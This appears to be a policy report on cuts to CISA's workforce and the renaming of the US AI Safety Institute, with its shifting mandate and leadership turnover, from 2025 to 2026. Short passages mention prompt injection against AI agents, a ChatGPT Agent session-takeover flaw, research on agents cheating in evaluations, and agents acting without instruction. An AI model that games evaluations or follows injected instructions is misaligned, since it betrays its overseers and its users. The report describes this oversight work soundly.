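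The last reductions of 2025 came during the autumn shutdown, when DHS sent layoff notices to 176 employees. The department indicated that most worked at CISA, but the firmest figure for the agency is 54. Gottumukkala said in a court filing that CISA had sent those notices on 11 October, all to staff in the Stakeholder Engagement Division, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS says shutdown layoffs at CISA will proceed despite court injunction* (2025). Two officials told Cybersecurity Dive that the layoffs also affected the chemical security unit and the Integrated Operations Division, which runs the round-the-clock watch centre. They said the Cybersecurity Division lost nobody in these layoffs.

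Unions had sued, and in mid-October a federal judge in San Francisco, Susan Illston, temporarily halted many shutdown layoffs. DHS and other departments replied that their notices did not affect programmes involving members of those unions (Bloomberg Government, *US Agencies Say Court Order Won't Stop Some Shutdown Layoffs*, 2025). After the judge issued a broader injunction, MeriTalk reported, CISA argued that it had planned its layoffs beforehand and that none of the 54 had union representation.

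The law that ended the shutdown on 12 November cancelled layoff notices issued since 1 October and barred new ones until the end of January. By its terms, it covered the notices at CISA. An ordinary appropriation would still have left the department free to lay off staff. The law did not help the much larger number of employees who had already resigned.

### Which units lost most

The Cybersecurity Division, CISA's largest, monitors federal networks for intrusions and provides defensive services to other agencies. CISA did not publish losses by unit, so the best figures come from employees who spoke anonymously to Cybersecurity Dive in June 2025. One said the division had lost close to 200 people, another said it had shrunk from around 1,100 to around 850, and someone else put the remaining staff at about 800.

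By even the mildest of these estimates, the resignations left the division with about 900 people, well below the 1,063 positions the administration proposed for it in its fiscal 2026 request. Congress could reject that request in full, but that would not bring back the people who resigned.

CISA's field staff shrank faster than the agency as a whole. The number of cybersecurity advisers, who help companies around the country find federal support, fell 41%, from about 164 to about 97. Each remaining adviser had to cover roughly 70% more territory. An adviser may be the only person at CISA whom a regional water company's engineers have met.

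### Dismissals at NIST

In February 2025, staff at NIST feared that the administration would dismiss as many as 500 probationary employees. Press reports named the AI Safety Institute as one of the likely targets, along with the CHIPS offices, which managed subsidies and research for the semiconductor industry. The institute was unusually exposed because it was only 15 months old, so most people it had hired directly would still have been new to their jobs. Dismissing employees based on length of service could have removed much of the institute without a decision to close it.

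NIST's dismissals in early March were much smaller, at about 70 people. They fell mainly on the CHIPS offices, which Bhakta says had to lay off more than half of their workforce. Judge Bredar's reinstatement order covered the Commerce Department too. The AI Safety Institute survived, and there is no good evidence that it lost a large share of its staff in this round. But its budget covers only a few dozen people, so even a handful of departures would matter.

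A person familiar with the cuts at CISA said in early 2025 that about half of the agency's AI experts had lost their jobs, which severely limited the help it could give the US AI Safety Institute in testing models before release. CISA's chief AI officer also left, and her office closed.

### Comparison with ordinary turnover

Some senior officials leave after any change of president. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2021) studied this in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government*, using federal personnel records from 1988 to 2011. They found that senior career employees were more likely to leave after elections, particularly at the start of a presidency and in agencies whose views diverged from the new president's. They also found tentative evidence that lower-ranking executives stay longer when posts open above them, hoping for promotion.

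The study suggests that CISA would have lost some senior people in 2025 even without a campaign to cut staff, because the president was openly hostile to the agency. But the data end in 2011 and cover no mass paid resignation programme like the one in 2025. Personnel records also show when people left but are weaker evidence of why. Ordinarily, when senior people leave, ambitious deputies remain who are ready to move up. At CISA, mid-level officials took the offers along with their superiors, and the dismissals removed recruits who might eventually have replaced those officials.

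CISA also shrank much faster than the rest of the government. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditing agency, found that the combined workforce of 22 major agencies fell by just over 11% between December 2024 and January 2026. CISA's fell by 29% over about the same period.

At the January hearing, Gottumukkala said CISA's attrition rate in 2025 was about 7.5%, below a government-wide rate of 9.25%, and that "we have the staff that we need", according to Cybersecurity Dive. A rate of 7.5% would mean about 250 departures from a workforce of CISA's size, a quarter of the actual net loss. He was probably excluding people who left through the special resignation programmes. He also declined to say whether CISA had studied how many staff it needed.

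### The rebuilding

CISA's leaders changed course within two months. In March 2026 Nick Andersen, who had replaced Gottumukkala as acting director, announced a plan to hire more than 300 people for critical jobs. MeriTalk reported that by June the target was 329 and about 180 tentative offers were due that month. Some of the new staff would go to the depleted regional and field offices, according to AFCEA, an association for defence and security professionals.

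Mullin set a larger goal. On 3 June he told Congress that CISA probably needed around 2,800 people, and later that month he said he wanted to recruit about 600. He expected this to take at least 12 months from when the Senate confirmed a new director, according to MeriTalk. He also said CISA was about half-staffed, which would imply that it needed well over 4,000 employees. The target of 2,800 fits his other figures better, and would still leave CISA almost 600 people short of its size in January 2025.

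In September, Andersen said that about 250 recruits had passed screening and were waiting for security clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) described the agency as preparing to bring them in. In November it was still unclear how many had started. At a hearing that month, Walkinshaw asked Mullin how many fully onboarded employees CISA had, and by Walkinshaw's account Mullin could not give a number. Mullin did say that the agency had "not missed a mission", according to *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages* (Newsroom America, 2026).

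Walkinshaw put CISA's workforce at roughly 2,200, slightly below the official count of 2,285 in March. He is a critic of the cuts and his figure is rounded, but it does not suggest that hires had outnumbered departures eight months after Andersen announced the hiring plan.

### Why recruits do not at once replace those who left

Clearance delays are part of the problem. CISA dismissed analysts who already held top-secret clearances, then had to wait while the government vetted their successors. If the agency chooses an analyst in June, that person may still be unable to do classified work in September.

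Contacts take longer to rebuild. A new adviser has to meet the utilities in a region and persuade their security staff that calling CISA is worthwhile. Those staff may hesitate if the previous adviser left without a handover. Some employees who expected reassignment passed their projects to colleagues in advance, but people who received a dismissal email had little chance to.

Experienced responders also took unwritten knowledge of vendors and past cases with them. Sometimes a service depends on one person's knowledge. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) lists David Stern, the driving force behind a CISA initiative to warn organisations about ransomware, among those who left. Recruits usually learn such things by working beside experienced colleagues, and CISA now has fewer of them.

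CISA may also struggle to recruit. Richard Forno, a cyber security academic, told Bhakta that the government was unlikely to appeal to cyber professionals because of how it treated its employees. Anyone who joins in 2026 will normally begin on probation, with the same weak protection as the people CISA dismissed in February 2025. In 2025, Ari Schwartz of the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, expected Congress to keep giving CISA more to do, and wondered whether the agency would hire contractors or try to rehire full-time staff. Contractors could start sooner, but their jobs would be just as easy to cancel.

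### Attempts to find out what CISA lost

On 20 August 2026, Walkinshaw, Thompson and three other House Democrats asked GAO to examine the effects of the cuts (Office of Rep. James Walkinshaw, 2026). They asked how the size, roles and locations of CISA's workforce, including its contractors, have changed over five years, which programmes changed as a result, and what effects the agency and infrastructure operators have noticed. They also asked what data CISA uses to decide whom it needs and whether its hiring strategy fits its present and future work.

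A GAO spokesperson told Greig the next day that the office had received the request and was still deciding whether and when to do the work. Walkinshaw mentioned the request again in November but had no findings to report.

In September Walkinshaw, Thompson and Delia Ramirez introduced a bill that would require CISA to assess its own workforce. The review would cover staff numbers, training and certifications, and specifically the agency's capacity for threat hunting and incident response (Starks, 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*). The armed forces use similar reviews to compare the units they have with the tasks they must perform. After Democratic gains in the November midterm elections, House Democrats planned to investigate the cuts at CISA (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dem lawmakers vow inquest into CISA cuts, intel policy*).

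## Mandates: a new name and new tasks for the AI Safety Institute, a narrower mission for CISA

A body with enough staff can still turn a report away if the problem lies outside its mandate, the work assigned to it by statute, executive order or the department in charge. Both bodies' mandates changed in 2025 without a vote in Congress. The Commerce Secretary rewrote the AI Safety Institute's mandate in a press statement. CISA's statute remained in place, but its new leaders chose which parts to prioritize and stopped some work.

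### What the institute was first asked to do

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which led to the institute's creation, on 30 October 2023. The order covered weapons and hacking, as well as discrimination, fraud, privacy, jobs and fake content. It gave NIST 270 days to write guidance on generative AI and on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. The order did not mention an AI Safety Institute; the Commerce Department set one up to carry out the department's share of the work.

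In March 2024 Elizabeth Kelly, the AI Safety Institute's first director, said it was working on reducing the risks of AI models and on watermarking, according to Nextgov. A watermark is a hidden signal that lets software identify synthetic images or text. The institute also worked with allied governments, partly so that companies would face similar expectations in different countries.

The AI Safety Institute's technical work was already leaning towards security. According to EA Crux Project, it signed its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, then tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its British counterpart. In January 2025 it published a second draft of its guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models, with one appendix on chemical and biological misuse and another on cyber misuse. The Trump administration later told the renamed centre to concentrate on these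 three dangers.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another directing agencies to review everything they had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy of American dominance in AI. The revocation did not abolish the institute, because the Commerce Department had created it. NIST also had AI duties under the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, a statute that no president can revoke. The institute operated for more than four months without a settled statement of its purpose.

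### Signs of change before the renaming

The institute's partners learned of the change before the public did, when NIST sent members of the institute's consortium a revised research agreement in early March 2025. *Wired*, which obtained the agreement, reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. In the earlier agreement, NIST had encouraged researchers to help find and correct models that discriminated by sex, race, age or wealth. In the new one, it asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". NIST also removed the work on labelling synthetic content and tracing its origin, and asked one working group for testing tools that would strengthen America's position in AI.

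The agreement governs what outside researchers contribute, so the revision affected their work. A university team that had joined to study unfair lending decisions, for example, no longer had an obvious place in the programme. NIST made the change by letter, three months before any official announced a new mandate.

*AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (Axios, 2025) reports that the institute was also absent from an international AI summit in Paris in February. The title indicates that the administration still planned to keep "safety" in the name at the end of May. One of Axios' two anonymous sources had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work. Five days later, the name no longer included "safety". The plan may have changed late, or the draft may already have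 been out of date when the source saw it.

### The statement of 3 June 2025

The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the change. In it, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, though the institute had never had the power to limit them. The closest Biden's order came to regulation was requiring developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, and a different part of the department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, handled that requirement. Carvao (2025), writing the day after the announcement, found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because he promised both to free innovators from national security standards and to hold AI systems to them.

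The tasks listed under this preamble are more precise. The centre was to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might endanger national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" leave room for other risks, but "demonstrable" is more restrictive. A tester can show that a model finds a software flaw, or that it helps a novice past a difficult step in growing a pathogen. It is much harder to show in advance that a model will deceive its operators once they rely on it, or that many slightly unfair decisions will add up to serious harm.

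Two of the six tasks concerned foreign AI. The centre was to compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign models and assess the state of international competition. It was also to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input). Some of this work is close to intelligence analysis, which is unusual for a measurement laboratory.

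The centre was to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help secure US dominance of international AI standards. The old institute had tried to agree on common tests with its foreign counterparts. The new centre would still need to work with them when a faulty model caused problems in several countries at once, but some of them work for the governments whose rules it was now supposed to oppose.

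The statement also made the centre the "primary point of contact" in the government for industry on testing and collaborative research. This helps developers, who might otherwise have to deal separately with the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security. But Lutnick did not make the centre a contact for academics, users or employees who had noticed something wrong.

| | Tasks |
|---|---|
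| Dropped | Authenticating and labelling AI-generated content; work on discriminatory models; "safety" as the name and stated purpose |
| Kept | Voluntary agreements with developers; testing of advanced models; guidelines and voluntary standards; cyber, biological and chemical risks; a home within NIST |
| Added | Assessing foreign models and international competition; searching for backdoors and foreign influence; opposing foreign regulation; serving as industry's main contact for testing and research |

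### The tasks in the AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which gave the seven-week-old centre a good deal more to do. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*, a secondary reference page, counts 17 separate tasks. Most of them fall into these groups:

- Evaluating the most advanced models for national security risks, together with their developers and with agencies that know about cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats.
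- Testing Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and checking foreign AI in critical infrastructure for backdoors.
- Writing guidance so that federal agencies can evaluate the AI they use, and holding meetings at least twice a year at which evaluators compare methods.
- Supporting a research programme, led by the defence research agency DARPA, on how AI models work internally and how to control them.
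- Helping DHS set up a centre through which companies would share information on AI-related security threats.
- Working with industry to bring AI into the standards, plans and equipment of incident response teams, and advising federal security chiefs during AI incidents.

The last two groups brought the centre into incident work for the first time. In the passage that Raunak and Cihon presented, the White House justified the incident task by the need to limit the damage to critical services "if systems fail". A system can fail without an attacker, so the plan allowed for a wider range of events than Lutnick's list of demonstrable risks. The research on control also went beyond that list.

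Other parts of the plan confirmed the narrowing. Under it, NIST was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies use to decide which risks to look for.

The plan did not create a budget line for the 17 tasks, so the centre's $10 million had to cover them as well as its earlier work. The centre had to choose which to do first. By April 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, it had six technical teams, including teams for cyber, for chemistry and biology, and for the security of AI agents.

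### From CAISI to CAISSI

The AI Safety Institute Consortium kept its name for almost a year after the institute had ceased to exist. In late May, the American National Standards Institute, which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, reported in *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) that the group had become the NIST AI Consortium. It would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, while also supporting AI in scientific research and promoting American technology.

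The original consortium had five working groups, which covered generative AI risk management, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. The new one has six task groups, but no group on synthetic content. It still works on risk, with one group drafting a standard for testing AI and another dealing with annotating AI risks.

The centre's second renaming began in September 2026, when Trump told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 29 September he signed the order, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

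Federal agencies must now use "super intelligence" or "SI" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The order gives SI the same definition that federal law already gives AI. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in statute. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, pointed out that the order created a terminology problem for companies' compliance programmes without changing the law.

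By 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was calling the centre CAISSI. A House bill from June, published by the House Science Committee (2026), would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The centre's tasks stayed almost unchanged after it was renamed. NIST still uses the June 2025 wording to describe them, with two differences. It replaces "AI" with "SI", and it says the centre is to work with "NIST staff", where Lutnick had named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. NIST kept the line about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical weapons.

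The new vocabulary causes a minor problem for people with something to report. Outside government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds, but in Washington it now also covers simple systems such as a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits. An engineer looking for federal advice on an "AI incident" may not realise that guidance on "SI control incidents" applies to an ordinary coding agent. Usage is also inconsistent. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

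### A new label, or a change in which harms count?

Some observers welcomed the 2025 renaming as a way of saving the institute. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, speaking for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name, with support from both parties. This reading has much in its favour. The centre stayed at NIST, as NIST (2025) assured its advisory committee a week after the announcement, and there is no sign that it lost most of its staff.

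The centre also continued testing AI systems. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the centre's testers had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined the flaws with other techniques to take over a session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British and American bodies have continued to run joint exercises, and the centre has published research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations. Before it was renamed, the centre had studied how attackers hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in the material they read, and it later used the same kind of test on Chinese models.

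NIST also lists agreements that the old institute might well have signed. One is with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to study data without exposing it. In another, with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, the centre agreed to help evaluate AI before other agencies buy it. In autumn 2026 the centre was asking for comments on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a dangerous task.

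The government's published assessments have shifted toward Chinese models. In late 2024 the institute and its British partner published joint assessments of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, two American models they had tested before release. The centre's most prominent assessments since then have been of Chinese models that were already public. It evaluated several DeepSeek models in 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that summer.

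In the 2025 evaluation, the centre found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions, a result useful to any company choosing a model. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models. The administration was removing misinformation from NIST's risk framework at the time, but the centre apparently still treated a model's false statements as a risk if they favoured Beijing.

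The centre's published work probably exaggerates how far its staff have shifted their time towards China. Tests of American models often involve trade secrets and unreleased products, so the results may go only to the developer, while nobody needs Z.ai's permission to publish an evaluation of its model.

The institute's methods and its relationships with developers changed little when it was renamed. A developer that worked with the institute in 2024 could do much the same work with the centre in 2026. For people worried about deepfakes or discrimination, the change was substantial, and it began with the March agreement, before the renaming. Carvao describes the new emphasis as a move from safety to "secure innovation", which fits both the continuity and the change fairly well.

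### The British renaming

Britain had made a similar change four months earlier. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would study how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also set up a team with the Home Office to work on criminal misuse.

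The Labour government in which Kyle served had inherited the institute from the Conservatives seven months earlier. It was not hostile to the institute, and its ministers did not accuse earlier officials of censorship. So a turn from safety to security does not by itself show that a new administration is punishing the old one. The American change probably partly reflects a wider loss of interest among governments in the social harms of AI, and partly a practical judgement that a technical body works best on dangers it can measure.

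The two mandates differ more outside technical work. Kyle did not ask the British institute to campaign against foreign regulation or to rank countries by their progress in AI. In October 2026 the government was giving it a role in drawing up principles for developing the most capable systems securely and transparently. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that progress had outpaced several methods of managing risk and that some dangers now appeared while a model was still in development. The institute said it did not want to impose requirements on developers, and it named CAISSI among its partners. Ministers could still rewrite its mandate because it too is part of a government department.

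### CISA's return to a core mission

Officials narrowed CISA's mission through speeches, memos and staff assignments. Kristi Noem said at her confirmation hearing in January 2025 that the agency had gone far off mission and should become smaller and more nimble. In early February, CISA put 17 employees who had worked with election officials on leave. Ten were regional specialists it had hired before the 2024 election to provide security assessments and training.

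On 14 February Bridget Bean, CISA's acting director, told staff that the agency was pausing all its election security work for a review. She also ended funding for a centre that election offices used to share information about threats. CISA completed the review in March but did not publish it. In April Trump ordered an investigation of Christopher Krebs, the director he had dismissed in 2020, and told officials to examine six years of CISA's activities for conduct that conflicted with his order against federal censorship. At a security conference in San Francisco that month, Noem said the agency's job was not to be a "Ministry of Truth".

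In its May 2025 budget outline, the White House defined CISA's core mission as defending federal networks and making critical infrastructure more secure. The case for this narrower mission starts with the agency's purpose. Congress set up CISA to protect computers and infrastructure, which is different work from deciding which posts about an election are false. An agency that gets involved in that, even if it only passes messages along, will make enemies, who may include the county officials and company executives whose trust it needs after an attack. Chinese hackers had also broken into American telecommunications and utility networks, and CISA had good reason to put its limited staff on that problem.

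Critics answered that CISA had already stopped the activity behind most of the complaints. Brian Scully, who led its work on misinformation, testified in the Missouri lawsuit that the agency decided in the spring of 2022 not to forward posts to social media companies during that year's elections. The staff on leave in 2025 included people who checked the security of election offices, work unrelated to online speech. In February, the bipartisan National Association of Secretaries of State asked Noem to preserve the agency's main security services for those offices.

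The decision to end election work is also hard to reconcile with the definition of the core mission. DHS designated election systems as critical infrastructure in January 2017, a category that also includes dams and power grids, so voter registration databases and ballot-counting machines were among the things CISA existed to protect. A strict return to the core mission could have ended the work on misinformation and kept the security checks.

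The White House stretched the argument further in the same budget outline by describing CISA's outside engagement offices, including international affairs, as part of a hub of censorship. People in both parties have made a respectable case for ending work on speech, but that case gives little support to closing the offices that keep CISA in touch with foreign agencies and private operators.

CISA's statute was broad enough to allow all this, because Congress listed the agency's duties without ranking them. It also let the president add work. An order of June 2026 called for new cybersecurity guidance and a clearing house for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities with AI, and gave tasks to CISA and the Treasury among others, according to ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial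 Intelligence* shows that some of the order's deadlines were only 30 days away. CISA was taking on this new area after losing a third of its staff in cuts justified as a way to focus its work.

### How a mandate decides which reports are in scope

An agency can change its priorities while keeping the same reporting form, telephone number and email address. The change affects what happens after a report arrives, when someone decides whether it deserves an analyst's time.

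Suppose a county clerk finds that an intruder has copied the voter register. CISA can still help, because the statute covers attacks on local governments. But the specialist who knew the county's systems may have left, and the analyst who takes the case has no election team to consult. If the clerk instead reports a fake recording of an official announcing the wrong polling day, CISA now has no reason to act, because no computer was attacked, and the clerk may get no reply. In 2020 CISA would probably have passed the report to the social media platforms.

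The boundaries are less settled in AI. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), presented at NIST's workshop in May 2026, sorts events by AI's role in them. An attack on an AI system fits the working definition of an incident that NIST shares with CISA's response playbook. AI can also be used to deceive people, for example by writing more convincing fraudulent emails. NIST's report on the workshop also covers harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

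Someone who found that a hiring model rejects older applicants would once have had an obvious contact in the consortium. The model's developer may still have an agreement with the centre, but nobody there is now assigned to investigate such a complaint. A report that the same model explains how to culture a dangerous virus would go straight to one of the centre's technical teams.

Whether an event involving an AI agent is in scope can depend on its cause. Suppose a bank's agent sends money to the wrong account. Under the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, this is a control incident if nobody told the agent to do it. If a criminal hid the instruction in an email that the agent read, the guidance treats the payment as an instructed action, and the bank has an ordinary cyber attack to report to CISA. On the first morning, when the bank has to decide whom to call, it probably doesn't know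 which has happened.

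## Leadership: acting heads, short tenures and White House direction

Someone senior has to settle cases like the bank's, where it is unclear which body should respond. The leaders of CISA and the AI centre have changed often since January 2025, and most have held the job temporarily. CISA has had three acting directors and no permanent one. The AI centre lost two directors in 2026 alone, one of them after four days.

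### What an acting head finds hard

An acting director of CISA has almost the same legal powers as a confirmed one. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 normally limits acting service to 210 days, or 300 at the start of a new presidency. However, an acting official may stay on while a nomination is before the Senate, so a slow nomination can keep one in place for a long time. The limit does not apply to the AI centre's director, who does not need Senate confirmation.

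Without a confirmed director, CISA has difficulty planning. Applicants know that a new director may change the hiring plan. Mullin's timetable for recruiting staff starts only when the Senate confirms a director, so each month without a vote could delay recruitment further.

An acting head is also in a weak position to defend a budget, because one who hopes for the permanent job has little to gain by telling Congress that the president has asked for too little money. A nominee for the permanent post, by contrast, makes promises to a Senate committee, whose members can later hold the new director to them. Gottumukkala said in January 2026 that CISA had enough staff, but his successor announced a hiring plan in March.

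Outside partners also need promises that will last. An acting director can sign the same agreement as a confirmed one, but can offer little assurance about who will be there to honour it.

An agency can keep responding to incidents under an acting head. After Trump dismissed Christopher Krebs in November 2020, Brandon Wales, a long-serving career official who knew the agency well, ran CISA for about eight months. During that time the agency dealt with the SolarWinds campaign, in which Russian hackers entered federal networks through tampered software updates. Most of CISA's senior career staff were still there. By June 2026, however, the administration had forced out nearly all of the agency's senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Such officials would normally keep the agency steady while the top job was empty.

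### CISA's three acting directors

| Head of CISA | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Jen Easterly | July 2021 to January 2025 | Confirmed by the Senate |
| Bridget Bean | January to May 2025 | Acting |
| Madhu Gottumukkala | May 2025 to February 2026 | Acting |
| Nick Andersen | Since February 2026 | Acting |

Bean was in charge when CISA paused its election work and offered staff money to leave. Gottumukkala, who had been South Dakota's chief information officer while Kristi Noem was governor, led the agency during the October layoffs. Andersen then began to rebuild the agency. CISA went from cutting staff to recruiting in just over a year, and no head stayed long enough to be responsible for both decisions.

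### The nomination of Sean Plankey

Trump nominated Sean Plankey, a former cyber official at the Energy Department and the White House, to run CISA in March 2025. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, placed a hold on the nomination to make CISA publish a 2022 report on security weaknesses in American telephone networks. Rick Scott, a Republican from Florida, later objected because of a dispute over a Coast Guard shipbuilding contract in his state.

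A hold is a senator's notice that he or she will refuse unanimous consent, which the Senate uses for most routine business. It cannot defeat a nominee with majority support, but Senate leaders have to use floor time to get around it, and they seldom do so for the head of an agency of CISA's size. Plankey withdrew in 2026 after his nomination had stalled for months (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*).

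### Michael LoSapio and the hearing of 19 November 2026

In early November 2026, Trump chose Michael LoSapio, chief information security officer at the data analytics company Palantir, to lead CISA. The agency had by then gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director, according to *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Some people in the industry questioned his plans for the agency and whether he would keep Andersen, according to *Some in cyber industry have qualms about Trump's latest CISA nominee* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Even a successful nomination would bring another change in leadership, and perhaps the departure of Andersen, who had started the hiring plan.

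LoSapio appeared before the Senate homeland security committee on 19 November. He compared CISA to the 911 emergency line and promised to analyze the gaps that the cuts had left and report back to the committee. He argued that more money did not necessarily mean more security, but said he would ask for a bigger budget if the analysis supported it. He declined to comment on that month's widespread technology outages because he was not inside the agency.

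Geller (2026), in *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*, described the nominee's answers as high-level. That is partly understandable, since a nominee has no access to the agency's staffing data. But CISA's losses had been public for more than a year, and he could have said which services to restore first.

LoSapio also shared the hearing with nominees for several other posts. One was Trump's choice for comptroller general, who heads GAO, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Nominations* (2026). House Democrats had asked GAO to examine CISA's losses, so the committee was considering new heads for both CISA and its auditor on the same day.

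In the most damaging exchange, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, asked who had won the 2020 election, and LoSapio repeatedly declined to answer directly. LoSapio then said he did not believe the Capitol had been attacked on 6 January 2021. Blumenthal told him he was disqualified from the post.

*Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the same day that Wyden and Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, both planned holds. *Tillis holds up Trump cybersecurity nomination over Jan. 6 denial* (Rowe, 2026) linked the delay to the outages, which had made the empty post more noticeable. Disagreement about the 2020 election, which had led Trump to dismiss CISA's first director six years earlier, was now making it harder to appoint a new one.

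No Senate vote on LoSapio had been reported by early December. Matishak had expected the committee to wait until after the late-November Thanksgiving recess, leaving only the last weeks of the session for a full Senate vote. If the session ends without one, the Senate will normally return the nomination and Trump will have to resubmit it. Democrats take control of the chamber in January, and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, who questioned LoSapio at the hearing, will chair the committee.

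### The AI centre's directors

| Head of the AI centre | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to February 2025 | Director |
| No permanent director | February 2025 to April 2026 | |
| Collin Burns | Four days in April 2026 | Director, removed |
| Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | Director, resigned |
| Arvind Raman | Since July 2026 | Acting, while also running NIST |

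Kelly left the AI Safety Institute about two weeks after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The institute had no permanent director when it was first renamed or when it took on the AI Action Plan's tasks.

The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, to fill the post in April 2026. The White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Earlier in the year the government had designated the company a supply chain risk because it would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

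When officials appointed Burns, they knew he had worked for a company whose models the centre tests, so the reversal suggests that Commerce and the White House had not agreed on who should choose the director. There is a reasonable case against hiring a director from such a company, because rival developers share unreleased products with the centre and may not want a competitor's former employee in charge.

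Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, was a more conventional appointment. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent three years as a vice president at MITRE. Fall resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that, according to a department official, everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim. Some reports said the White House had forced Fall out, but the department has described his departure only as a resignation.

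Raman then became acting head while continuing to run the rest of NIST as its director. He had already spent several weeks assessing candidates for the permanent post. Officials expected to name someone within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

The centre made new commitments to companies during this turnover. On 5 May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Later that month, the department removed the section of its website describing the agreements and gave no explanation. The removal would not in itself cancel the agreements, but a company that began discussing its agreement in early April could have dealt with four heads of the centre by the end of July, counting whoever was in charge before Burns.

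### Who directs the centre now

The AI centre's staff formally report to Raman, who reports to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, but the White House has taken a growing part in running the centre.

Reuters, citing The Information, reported on 12 October that six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Three senior officials from the centre were to move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI.

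If the dates are right, Lutnick issued the invitation in about April, the month the White House removed Burns. White House involvement would then have begun before Fall resigned, and Fall would have shared control of the centre for the whole three months. The arrangement would also be hard to explain as a way to cover for an empty post.

In a November story carried by ABC News, the Associated Press cited two former government officials who said people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This account and The Information's both rely on anonymous sources. They agree that authority was moving from Commerce to the White House but differ on how formal the change was. The Information described a plan to move three officials, not the whole centre.

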